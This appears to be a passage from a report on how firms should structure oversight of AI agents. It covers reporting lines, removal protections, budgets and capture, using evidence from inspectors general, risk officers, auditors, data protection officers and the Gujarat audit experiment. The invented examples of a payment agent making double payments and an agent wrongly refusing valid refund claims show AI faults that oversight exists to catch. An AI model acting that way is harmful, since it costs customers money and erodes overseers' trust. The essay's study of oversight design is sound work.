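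This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a new title to make a firm safer, but less of one for the argument about reporting lines, because public documents did not show whether a CRO really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to study CROs that way, so the evidence on them comes only from the comparison with banks that already complied. Those banks had chosen to have a risk officer before the law required it, and may have taken the job more seriously.

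Hiring a risk officer might encourage risk-taking. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used riskier derivatives after hiring a CRO. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances elsewhere. The accounts manager could easily reason the same way and let the agent release larger payments, assuming that the new head of agent oversight will catch any mistakes.

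### Why auditors may soften reports to the board

The bank studies compare whole organisations, which differ in more than their reporting lines. An experiment can change only the reporting line. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud for a report either to management or directly to the audit committee. When the risk was high, the auditors gave lower ratings to the committee than to management, because they felt more personally threatened by reporting it to the committee. This is a drawback of the standard advice, which favours the committee because managers may be the ones committing the fraud.

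Reporting a fault to the board has consequences that telling a manager does not. If the employee in accounts tells her manager about the double payments, he can fix the agent without anyone else finding out. If she tells the audit committee, she exposes him to the people who supervise his boss. The directors may ask why she didn't find the fault sooner, and they may want proof she does not yet have. Afterwards, she still has to work with the managers she has embarrassed. Rating the fault as less serious lets her say that she raised it without starting a fight. This explanation goes beyond what the experiment measured, but Norman and colleagues also conclude that the audit committee can itself threaten an auditor's independence.

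Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, asked 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry to rate the risk of a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. The reporting line made a significant difference only in versions of the case where the company used its audit department to train future managers. In those versions, auditors gave ratings closer to management's wishes when they reported to management than when they reported to the committee. A line to the board may therefore matter most when auditors hope for a job from the people they audit.

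The same auditors also made an overall recommendation on the investment, which management wanted. To the researchers' surprise, the recommendations that went to the committee were more favourable than those that went to management. This resembles the softening that Norman and colleagues found in reports about fraud. In both experiments the auditors worked on invented cases with no real job at stake, so the effect in a firm could be larger or smaller.

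The board can still be the right place to send reports, even if they are softer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the employee would report 90 per cent of the serious faults she sees to her manager, and he would act on 30 per cent of those reports, correcting 27 per cent of the faults. If she would report only 60 per cent to the audit committee, but it would get action on 70 per cent of those reports, 42 per cent of the faults would be corrected. The committee remains the better choice unless she reports fewer than about 39 per cent of the faults to it. The experiments identify a drawback of reporting to the board, and the bank studies suggest, on weaker evidence, that the benefits can outweigh it.

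### Compliance inside or outside the legal department

For compliance officers, the dispute is usually over whether they should report to the general counsel, the firm's chief lawyer. Many compliance questions are legal ones, such as whether a payment breaks a rule or whether the firm must tell a regulator. Separate departments may give managers different answers, and managers will tend to prefer the more convenient one. The general counsel may also have more influence with the chief executive, as one of The Practice's interviewees observed, and a compliance officer inside the legal department can draw on some of that influence.

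Lawyers can offer more confidentiality too. Legal privilege protects communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice, which may make a firm more willing to investigate a problem and write down what it finds. It protects the employee who reports the problem less, because the privilege normally belongs to the firm, which can give it up and pass on what she said.

An overseer who reports to the general counsel answers to someone who also has to defend the firm. If an agent wrongly refuses some customers' refund requests, an overseer who discovers this wants to count the refusals, tell the engineers and have the customers paid. A general counsel who expects a lawsuit has good professional reasons to share the count with only a few people and to avoid the word "wrongly" until someone has checked the contracts. That may be excellent advice for the firm, but if she is also the overseer's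 boss, the directors may receive a legal assessment of the firm's exposure when they need a plain statement that the agent is refusing valid claims.

US authorities differ in how much they prescribe about reporting lines. The Justice Department leaves the choice to the company, but in its guidance it directs prosecutors to ask whether compliance sits in the legal department, under a business unit or on its own, whether it has a direct line to the board or audit committee, and whether senior managers attend when compliance staff meet directors. The health department's inspector general is stricter, advising healthcare organisations in 2023 guidance that the compliance officer should report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. The officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, or give the organisation legal or financial advice.

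Such guidance has some value because it reflects what officials have seen go wrong, but it does not measure what works. The bank studies measured share returns, profits and risk, not misconduct. They support a compliance officer's independence from the general counsel only by loose analogy, because a CRO usually contends with a chief executive who wants growth rather than a lawyer who wants caution. The better argument for separation is that defending the firm legally and discovering its faults sometimes require different wording in the same report. A firm that keeps compliance within the legal department can partly meet this objection by letting the compliance officer write to the board directly, with the general counsel's opinion attached.

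### Distance from managers and the cost in information

Managers and engineers know things that are never logged, such as which supplier sends its bills in two formats, which update they rushed and which alert everybody ignores. An overseer who reports to the board may stop hearing about these things. The panel that opposed tighter limits on removing inspectors general worried about this, and the concern has some force for reporting lines too. Directors cannot make up for the lost information, because they know less about the agent than the overseer does.

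Speed makes the problem worse. One reason risk managers might fail, according to Ellul and Yerramilli, is that traders can change a bank's exposure faster than even a sophisticated risk team can follow. Similarly, an accounts team can connect an agent to a new payment system in an afternoon, and an overseer who relies on the papers for the next board meeting will find out weeks later.

However, the objection is mostly about where the overseer spends her time, which a firm can decide separately from who has power over her. She can attend the accounts team's weekly meetings and read its plans while reporting to a board committee that decides her pay. Colleagues will still be somewhat guarded because she can write to the board, even if they see her often. But giving a manager control of her appraisal would not make them much more open with her. It would mainly give the manager influence over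 what she does with what they tell her.

### Two principals at once

IGs work inside the agency they oversee but answer to both its head and Congress. The agency head has general authority to supervise the IG but may not stop an audit or investigation, except in some departments for matters such as national security. The IG's regular reports go to the agency head, who must send them to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. Congress can then weigh the IG's findings against any objections. The statute also fixes the pay of IGs whom the president appoints, so neither the agency head nor Congress can offer a raise in return for a milder report.

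Two principals may also want different work from the overseer, and each may suspect her of serving the other, as happened to inspectors general in Sherman Funk's account. For example, the chief executive may ask for a quick review of a new agent while the committee wants a careful study of an old one. If the charter does not settle whose request takes priority, the person who sets her pay will probably decide. The table compares the main options for an overseer in a firm.

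| The overseer reports to | What she gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General counsel | Legal advice and a boss with influence over the chief executive | Findings may reach the board in a form that suits the firm's legal defence |
| Chief executive | Someone who can order the accounts manager to act the same day | The chief executive may want the savings as much as the manager does |
| Board committee | Readers who can overrule the chief executive | The committee may meet rarely, understand little or frighten her into caution |
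| Chief executive and board committee | Daily access to managers and a way round them | Nobody settles conflicting demands, or one principal quietly controls her pay |

### The head of agent oversight

It seems best for a head of agent oversight to answer to two principals, the committee and the chief executive, provided that the firm explicitly assigns each of the four powers. She should choose what to examine, under a plan that the committee approves. The chief executive could ask for extra reviews but not cancel one. The committee should decide her pay and any dismissal. Her findings should go to the committee and the chief executive at the same time, in her own words, and managers should get a fixed time to add a reply. The chief executive would handle ordinary administration, such as office space and leave. Anthropic's published policy leaves much of this open for its Responsible Scaling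 Officer.

The line to the chief executive lets the overseer report faults quickly. The agent in the invented accounts department makes 96 double payments a day. If the overseer finds the fault just after a quarterly meeting and can report only to the committee, the agent will make about 8,600 more before the next meeting. She needs to be able to tell an executive that day, with a copy to the committee's chair so that the executive cannot hold the report back. The committee should also meet more often than once a quarter while the firm is adding agents. The bank figures are too weak to set an exact number of meetings, but they don't suggest that four a year are enough.

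Whoever runs the teams that build or deploy the agents should hold none of the four powers. That person may be the technology chief in a software company or the finance chief in the invoice case, and either might seem a natural boss for the overseer because they understand the work. The general counsel is a better choice, but still a poor one for an overseer whose findings could become evidence against the firm.

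The experiments also suggest keeping the overseer in regular contact with the committee. If she writes only when something is badly wrong, every message is an accusation and she has a reason to tone it down. A monthly report with the same figures each time, including the number of double payments even when it is zero, would make bad news more routine. The committee could also meet her regularly without managers in the room, so that a private meeting is not itself a sign of trouble. The experiments tested neither measure, but both are easy to adopt, and a firm could check whether they work by comparing the ratings in her drafts with those in the reports the directors receive.

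A small firm may have no audit committee and a board made up of its founders. It could give the committee's role to one outside director, or to an adviser with a written right to see the findings and speak to the owners. If the founders hold every board seat and also run the agents, the overseer has no one above them in the firm to report to and must rely on them to listen. Customers or lenders who need more assurance will have to ask for an outside check.

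## Appointment, tenure and removal

A firm that lets only a board committee dismiss its head of agent oversight must also decide what grounds the committee needs, how much notice it must give and what happens if someone ignores the rules. US law has addressed some of these questions for inspectors general since 1978, but a mass dismissal in January 2025 showed that the rules gave them little protection.

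### How an IG gets and loses the post

Seventy federal IGs hold posts created by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president nominates the 33 who serve departments and large agencies, and the Senate votes on each. Under *5 U.S.C. § 403*, the president must choose them "without regard to political affiliation" and solely for their integrity and proven ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations. A council of IGs recommends candidates. Another 30 IGs serve smaller bodies, such as the National Science Foundation, and are appointed by the agency's head without a Senate vote. The other seven come under separate statutes.

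The Senate can reject a political ally whom the president nominates as inspector general, but it has no vote when an agency head appoints the inspector general. A firm has the same weakness if its chief executive chooses who examines the AI agents he or she wants to deploy.

The president and agency heads can each remove the inspectors general (IGs) they appoint. If a board runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing. The Postal Service's IG has the strongest protection described in the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020). Seven of the nine governors must agree to the removal, and it must be "for cause" (a good reason such as misconduct or neglect of duty). Most IGs can be removed without cause, but whoever removes them must notify both houses of Congress in writing at least 30 days beforehand.

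Congress introduced the 30-day rule in 2008 and tightened it in 2022. The earlier law required only the "reasons" for a removal. The amended U.S. Code requires a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The 2022 act also limited the circumstances in which anyone can put an IG on leave. Without that limit, a president could give 30 days' notice and put the IG on leave the same day.

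The same act requires an acting IG to be chosen from certain officials who already work in IG offices, so an agency's managers can no longer fill the post temporarily. If a post stays empty for a long time without a nominee, the president must report to Congress.

### The dismissals of 2020 and January 2025

Ronald Reagan removed all 15 IGs when he took office in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024). A House committee later concluded that the removals had disrupted the IGs' offices and, more seriously, had created the impression that IGs were political appointees who leave with each administration. After that, IGs customarily stayed when the presidency changed hands.

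In 2020 Donald Trump removed the IGs of the State Department and the intelligence community and replaced the acting IGs at the Defense and Transportation Departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020) notes that he gave Congress advance notice each time he removed a permanent IG. He said he "no longer" had "confidence" in the official. Senators from both parties objected that this was too little explanation. But Barack Obama had given much the same reason for removing an IG in 2009, and a federal appeals court held in *Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Service* (2011) that it met the law's minimal requirement for "reasons". A president could therefore comply while giving Congress almost no information, which helps to explain why Congress required detailed reasons in 2022.

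On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump removed 17 IGs without following the new rule either. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the president's personnel office sent the IGs a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress received neither 30 days' notice nor reasons specific to each case. Within weeks Trump also dismissed the IG of the US Agency for International Development, who had just reported publicly on the harm done by the agency's funding freeze and staff cuts. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) call this retaliation in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*. As New York State's own IG, Lang has a stake in the argument, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

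Eight of the 17 dismissed IGs sued. Government lawyers replied, TribLive reported, that the president could remove IGs "at any time and with no preconditions", because the statute put the duty to notify Congress and the power to remove in separate sentences. Another of the 17, Eric Soskin of the Transportation Department, filed a brief supporting the government. He argued, with help from the conservative legal group America First Legal, that the Constitution lets the president remove IGs at will.

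Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief in February 2025 and refused reinstatement in September. She called it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But if she reinstated the IGs, he could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later, and she did not consider the loss of 30 days of work an irreparable harm that would justify reinstatement. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, which it did in June 2026. In late July 2026 the eight still had no relief, and both sides were preparing to ask for a judgment without a trial.

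### Notice, cause and getting the post back

The IGs won their legal argument but still lost their jobs, largely because the law promised them only notice. Under a notice rule, an overseer stays in the job for a few more weeks and someone else receives an explanation, so even perfect enforcement by a judge could restore only those weeks. A for-cause rule lets an overseer keep the post unless she gives good reason for her removal. If she is removed without such a reason with three years left in her term, she can claim all three.

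Advance notice of a removal mainly helps the people who receive it, because it gives them time to object. Several senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors general, but Congress was not a party to the case. A duty to notify a firm's board will likewise achieve little if the directors learn of the removal afterwards and do nothing.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a related case about a for-cause rule, the Supreme Court held six to three that Congress may not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. On the same day, it reached the opposite result for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior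 whom the president can remove.

Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor in the second case, keeps her post while the litigation continues. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the president had not given her notice of the charges or a chance to answer them, as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports. She too had a right to notice, but she also had a right to reply and could be removed only on limited grounds. She also never had to persuade a judge to reinstate her after someone else had taken over her office.

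The government dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, by email in July 2025, although the law allowed removal only for cause, with notice and an opportunity to respond. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) considered whether those limits were constitutional. He ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay, and it appealed (Lorrain, 2026, *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce*). Even with a for-cause rule, she had been out of work for 15 months when she won.

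A stronger rule for IGs is now harder to obtain. Garvey (2021) concluded in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* that Congress could probably give most of them for-cause protection, but warned that the law was still changing. *Slaughter* has since made that conclusion doubtful for IGs appointed by the president. Contributors to Lawfare argue that Congress can still protect inferior officers because a superior can override their decisions. This may help IGs appointed by agency heads.

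These constitutional limits do not apply to private firms, so a board can give its overseer the protection that Congress may no longer be able to give an IG.

### Vacancies and acting IGs

Whoever removes an overseer usually has some say in choosing the replacement. By September 2025 the Senate had confirmed a former senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs as that department's IG, and the president had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices. One of them, at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were obstructing her office's investigation of staff cuts. Her replacement came from an IG office, as the 2022 act requires, but the act still lets the president choose among eligible candidates. Public Citizen, a campaigning group critical of the administration, judged that most of the replacements for dismissed IGs had questionable independence, close ties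 to the administration or a record of misconduct.

An acting IG who wants the permanent job, or wants to keep the temporary one, has a reason to avoid trouble. The Government Accountability Office surveyed IGs and their staff about this in 2018 and summarised the results in *Inspectors General* (2020). Most permanent IGs did not think acting IGs were inherently less independent in their judgement, but most thought they looked less independent. Permanent IGs and staff also saw advantages in an acting head from inside the office, who already knows the agency and the work. These are the opinions of people inside the system, some of whom had been acting IGs or had worked for them.

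Appearances matter because the office depends on people bringing it information. GAO warns that potential whistleblowers may stay silent if they think an acting IG will give their names to colleagues in management. The office would then learn of fewer faults, even if the acting IG never disclosed a name.

Career auditors can finish the audits on their list without a permanent head, so output may not fall during a vacancy and counting reports would not reliably reveal the problem. Eichenthal and colleagues note that IG offices mostly measure themselves by arrests, indictments, savings and money recovered. In the 2024 financial year, 73 federal offices with more than 14,000 employees reported financial results of about $71 billion. An office could match last year's total while its acting head avoided the programme that mattered most to the agency's leaders. In the invented accounts department,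 a temporary overseer might issue her usual 12 reports a year, all competent, on passwords and expense claims, and never examine the payment agent. A committee would notice only if it compared the reports with the plan it had approved.

### Data protection officers in European firms

A closer precedent for private firms is the data protection officer, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint. The officer monitors whether the organisation complies with data protection law. Under Article 38, the officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out the role's tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing" them.

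The GDPR's protection of data protection officers against dismissal depends on the employer's motive. EU regulators accept that a firm can dismiss an officer for theft or harassment, and Article 38 does not stop it from closing the officer's department to save money. An officer who suspects that the savings are a pretext has to show that the firm dismissed her for her work, and the firm holds most of the evidence.

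In 2018 Leistritz, a German engineering company, gave notice to its data protection officer within six months of appointing her, because it was restructuring and planned to outsource the work. German law protects these officers more strongly than the GDPR does. When a firm is obliged to have an officer, it can end her employment only for "just cause", meaning something serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The German courts that first heard the case held that the restructuring was not just cause. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Leistritz* (2022) that a country may protect officers this strongly, even against dismissals unrelated to their work, provided that firms can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or fails to do the job properly.

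In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the company had removed an officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The Court again accepted the German rule, as long as it did not prevent the removal of an officer with a conflict of interest. Such a conflict exists if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the firm processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that the chair of a works council typically cannot also serve as the officer. An overseer of AI agents would have a similar conflict if she also decided which tasks the agents take on.

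Twenty-five European data protection authorities ran a coordinated review in 2023 of how the role works in practice, and received more than 17,000 replies from organisations and their officers. Most officers described their position fairly positively. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, nevertheless reported in January 2024 that some organisations had no officer when they needed one, and that others gave the officer too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. Officers who worried about their employer's reaction may have answered cautiously, so the problems could be worse than the replies suggest. Protection from dismissal had evidently not guaranteed officers adequate resources or access to senior managers. The review was not designed to test whether officers with stronger protection, such as those in Germany, report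 more faults.

### Fixed terms, causes and consent

A fixed term lets an overseer plan on having the job until a set date, and lets the firm replace her when the term ends without accusing her of anything. But if the term is renewable, an overseer whose term ends in March may find it difficult to send the board a damaging report in January. A single non-renewable term removes that pressure, but the firm then loses a good overseer just when she knows it well, and she will still need another job.

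Data protection officers in the EU's own institutions serve for three to five years and can be reappointed. An institution can dismiss one early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate authority, agrees. Most firms have no such authority to ask, and banks come closest to having one. Under the Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer, and the bank should disclose the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

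Requiring the board's consent for removal is easy to arrange, but it offers limited protection if directors usually follow the chief executive. Requiring the consent of the independent directors, or of two-thirds of them, would make removal harder. For-cause protection restricts even a hostile board, but how much depends on the list of causes. Serious misconduct, incapacity, an undisclosed conflict of interest and persistent failure to carry out the approved plan are reasonable grounds. "Loss of confidence" should not be on the list, because it would cover almost any dismissal, including one for an honest report.

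The main objection to strong protection is that a firm may appoint a poor overseer. An overseer who cannot read an agent's logs will keep missing faults, and she may be hard to remove because incompetence takes time to prove. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good overseer gets 35 per cent of faults corrected if she can be dismissed at will and 45 per cent if she is protected, because she reports more of what she finds. A poor one manages 15 per cent either way. Without protection, the firm replaces a poor overseer with a good one after a year and averages 30 per cent over four years. With protection, it keeps her for all four years and averages 15 per cent. On these figures, protection is the better policy unless more than four in ten appointees are poor.

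The firm could also start with a probationary year, in which the committee can end the appointment more easily. In the same example, probation would be better than immediate protection if more than about one appointee in nine were poor, since the firm could remove a poor appointee after one year. But a manager might use that year to get rid of someone who finds too much, so the committee should make the decision itself, after reading the appointee's reports and hearing from her in private. It should also test candidates beforehand, for example by asking them to find planted faults in a sample of an agent's logs.

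### What a firm can bind itself to

Most employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. A firm can give up that freedom in the overseer's contract, in its bylaws (the company's governing rules) or in a board committee's charter.

| Protection | Where to write it | How the firm could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice and detailed reasons to every director | Contract and committee charter | Send the notice late, or put her on leave meanwhile |
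| A fixed term | Contract | Decline to renew it |
| Removal only for listed causes | Contract, with the same list in the bylaws | Dismiss her anyway and pay damages |
| Consent of two-thirds of the independent directors | Bylaws | Amend the bylaws, or replace the directors |
| Keeping the post and her access until a hearing ends | Contract and bylaws | Close the office |

The overseer can enforce a contract herself, but she can usually recover only money. US courts seldom order a private employer to keep someone on, so a firm can generally remove her if it is willing to pay the rest of her salary. For a large firm, two years' pay may be a small price for avoiding an awkward report. A bylaw, by contrast, can deny the chief executive the power to dismiss her. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, bylaws can set how a company chooses its officers and how long they serve,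 and can require more than a simple majority for a board decision. However, the board can often amend the bylaws, and a committee charter is usually even easier to change. To make the protection last, shareholders can require their own vote on any amendment that weakens it.

The cases of Cook and the IGs suggest that the most useful clause keeps the overseer in place during a dispute. The contract and bylaws could provide that a dismissal takes effect only after she has seen the reasons, replied in writing and had a hearing before the independent directors. Until then she would keep her access to the agents' logs and her right to write to the board. The firm would need an exception for cases in which she herself might endanger people or destroy evidence, and her deputy should then take over, not someone the accounts manager picks. The contract could also send disputes to an arbitrator with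 express power to reinstate her. Arbitration would usually be quicker than a lawsuit, but it would come too late if the firm had already replaced her and her staff had left.

A four-year term after a probationary year seems reasonable for a head of agent oversight, with removal only for listed causes and by a vote of two-thirds of the independent directors. These directors should decide on any renewal a year before the term ends, so that she does not spend her last months waiting for an answer. A much longer term would protect her better, but knowledge of AI agents becomes outdated quickly, and the firm may need different skills in five years. Her deputy should have the same protection from dismissal, because he or she will do the job if the head leaves. A small firm may not be able to promise four years' pay, but it can still promise not to dismiss her until an outside director has read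 her latest findings.

### When the whole team disappears

Protecting an officer from removal does not prevent a firm from closing her whole office. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023 as part of cuts affecting 10,000 employees, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. It did not need to find fault with anyone on the team, and it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules. The team advised product designers and was not an independent oversight office, but a firm could close such an office in the same way. Leistritz tried to remove a single officer in a similar way, and Germany's unusually strict rule was the only obstacle.

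The chief executive could announce that the firm is moving agent oversight into the engineering department to improve efficiency. The overseer keeps her title, salary and contract until her term ends, but her four analysts now work for the people whose agents they used to check. Nobody has dismissed her, so neither the for-cause clause nor the hearing applies.

To prevent this, the bylaws should protect the office as well as its head. Closing the office, merging it, outsourcing its work or moving its staff should require the same vote, notice and reasons as dismissing the overseer. Outsourcing can be sensible, for instance when a small firm cannot recruit people with the right skills, so the bylaws should leave the decision to the directors rather than forbid it. Before they vote, the directors should receive a list of the office's open findings and the name of the person who will take over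 each one. The old office should keep working until the new arrangement has staff, access to the logs and a way to report to the board. Otherwise the agents could go without independent oversight for several months.

Bylaws cannot protect the oversight office from every reorganisation. A new owner can rewrite them after buying the firm, and a firm close to bankruptcy may cut every post it can. To protect themselves, lenders, insurers or large customers could make the office a condition of their contracts and require the firm to tell them if the office closes. They would then have their own grounds to object, and could withdraw their money or business if the firm went ahead.

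## Budgets, pay and careers as routes to capture

An overseer with a secure contract and direct access to the board can still have good reasons to please the accounts manager. The finance chief may set her budget, her bonus may rise with the savings from the payment agent, and she may hope to run a product team when her term ends. She may also like the manager, and she relies on him to tell her which suppliers cause trouble. Any of these pressures could lead her to play down the double payments without anyone breaking the rules on her removal.

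Many internal auditors work in roughly this position. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* describes a 2015 global survey in which about 80 per cent of North American heads of audit reported functionally to the board or its audit committee, but managers formally evaluated 61 per cent of them. The committee often reviews that evaluation, but an audit executive in Zimbabwe said it usually accepts what managers have written.

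### How often managers press auditors to change findings

Larry Rittenberg, a business professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed about 500 North American heads of audit for their book *The Politics of Internal Auditing*. According to Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*, 54.7 per cent had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, 49 per cent to stay out of a high-risk area, and 31.5 per cent to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

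The figure was much lower in the global survey, which drew 14,518 respondents from 166 countries. About 10,000 of them answered the question about pressure, and 23 per cent said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding during their career. Another 11 per cent preferred not to answer.

Rank explains part of the gap. The North American survey covered only heads of audit, who have to defend findings to senior executives, whereas 44 per cent of the global sample were staff auditors. But only 29 per cent of heads of audit in the global survey reported pressure, or 34 per cent if everyone who declined to answer is counted as having been pressured. Region explains little, since the figure for North American auditors of all ranks was 25 per cent. The wording probably matters more. Auditors might regard a request to tone down a paragraph as "modifying" a finding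 but not as "significantly" modifying a valid one. Miller also describes the North American study as a "flash survey", and auditors who had been pressured may have been more likely to answer it.

The surveys asked whether auditors had received such instructions, not whether they obeyed them, so neither figure measures capture. Each auditor also judged whether the finding was sound, and some managers who objected may have been right. Journal of Accountancy's *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors’ objectivity* (2015) reports that a conversation between the auditor and the executive sometimes settled the matter. On the other hand, an auditor who knows what the chief executive dislikes may leave it out of the first draft without being told to, and a survey would count that auditor as free from pressure. Still, even the lower figure shows that a head of audit has a substantial chance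 of facing such an instruction at some point.

Of the auditors in the global survey who resisted pressure, a third said they or their team had been left out of meetings, and 18 per cent had lost opportunities. Budget cuts affected 4 per cent, while demotions and pay cuts affected about 1 per cent each. A contract can forbid a demotion or a pay cut, but it is much harder to write one that prevents informal exclusion. Some respondents described subtler financial penalties, such as a freeze on pay rises for audit staff while other departments received them.

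Pressure can also come from within the oversight office. Among staff auditors who had felt pressure, 44 per cent named their own audit department as a source. Rittenberg suggests that some of them may have raised trivial issues or written poor drafts, though the data do not show whether they did. A head of audit who wants to stay on good terms with executives could also pass their wishes down to her staff. Protecting only the head of agent oversight therefore leaves her analysts exposed to pressure from within the office.

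### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence about money, because it measured whether auditors reported truthfully. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for audits that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests some auditors skipped some measurements.

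Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
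- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

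The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these factories without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very low figure would have been less believable. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

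About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new system, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept money from the factory to falsify the results. And if factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, even with back-checks.

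### What carries over to employees

Back-checks should transfer well to AI agents, and may be easier than for pollution, because a payment log can be reviewed again months later, while pollution changes between visits. Someone outside the oversight office could repeat a random fifth of its reviews and compare the results. If the overseer softened five reports in a year, and the second reviewer could always tell, the chance that all five escaped a back-check would be about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice the reviewer would miss some. Back-checks also work better for counting double payments than for judging whether the agent is ready to handle larger sums, since two honest reviewers may disagree about the agent's readiness.

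If a firm has several overseers, it is useful to assign them to agents at random, so that the accounts manager can't ask for the one who was easy on him last year. A new overseer has to learn how the department works, so it would be sensible for each assignment to last about a year. A firm with only one overseer can't assign at random, but it could choose some of her reviews at random so that managers have less influence over what she examines.

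A firm can only partly reproduce the central payment used for auditors in Gujarat. It can fund oversight from a budget that the board committee approves, so that the accounts department doesn't pay for its own reviews, but the money still comes from the company that benefits from the agent. The Gujarat auditors worked for outside firms with other clients and were paid from a fund outside the factories. An internal reviewer works for one employer, whose profits affect her job however it arranges its budgets.

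Paying overseers for accuracy could work where back-checks give a reliable answer. They should not be paid by the number of faults they report, because that would reward them for filling their reports with trivial ones. More accurate reports will not do much good by themselves. The factories in Gujarat faced a regulator that could close them, and the accounts manager needs some comparable reason to fix the agent.

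### When oversight leads to a management job

Some firms use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. A promising employee spends a few years there, learns how the company works and then moves into a business unit. This helps the audit team recruit ambitious people, but an auditor may then be examining her next boss.

In their experiment on reporting lines and a disputed investment, Hoos and colleagues found that auditors were more favourable to the investment, which management wanted, when the company in the case used internal audit in this way. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman, in which auditors were less objective when they expected to move into senior management. Giving the board's audit committee more control over promotions also made the auditors less objective. Perhaps auditors who want a promotion try to please whoever can grant it. If so,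 moving the decision from managers to directors would not make them more candid.

In a 2011 study by Messier and colleagues, external auditors saw internal auditors as less objective, and relied less on their work, when the company used its internal audit department as a training ground. The study measured perceptions, so it does not show how often internal auditors soften findings to help their careers.

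### Acting inspectors general and the people they oversee

The head of an oversight office may have career hopes too. Charles Edwards, the deputy IG at the US Department of Homeland Security, was acting head of the IG's office until December 2013. That year two senators passed on whistleblowers' claims that he used staff for personal errands and retaliated against employees who challenged him. Edwards called the claims "completely without merit", and he resigned as head of the office days before he was due to testify. In April 2014 a Senate subcommittee reported that he had altered or delayed reports to accommodate senior officials in the department and had "jeopardized the independence" of his office, according to Federal News Network. The department's secretary then put him on leave.

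*Watching the Watchdogs*, by the campaigning group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), treats his case as part of a wider problem. Agency heads routinely get to vet candidates for permanent IG, so an acting IG who wants the job is "auditioning" before the executives he is supposed to investigate. Protection from dismissal does little about this, because an official can influence him without threatening him, simply by being in a position to help.

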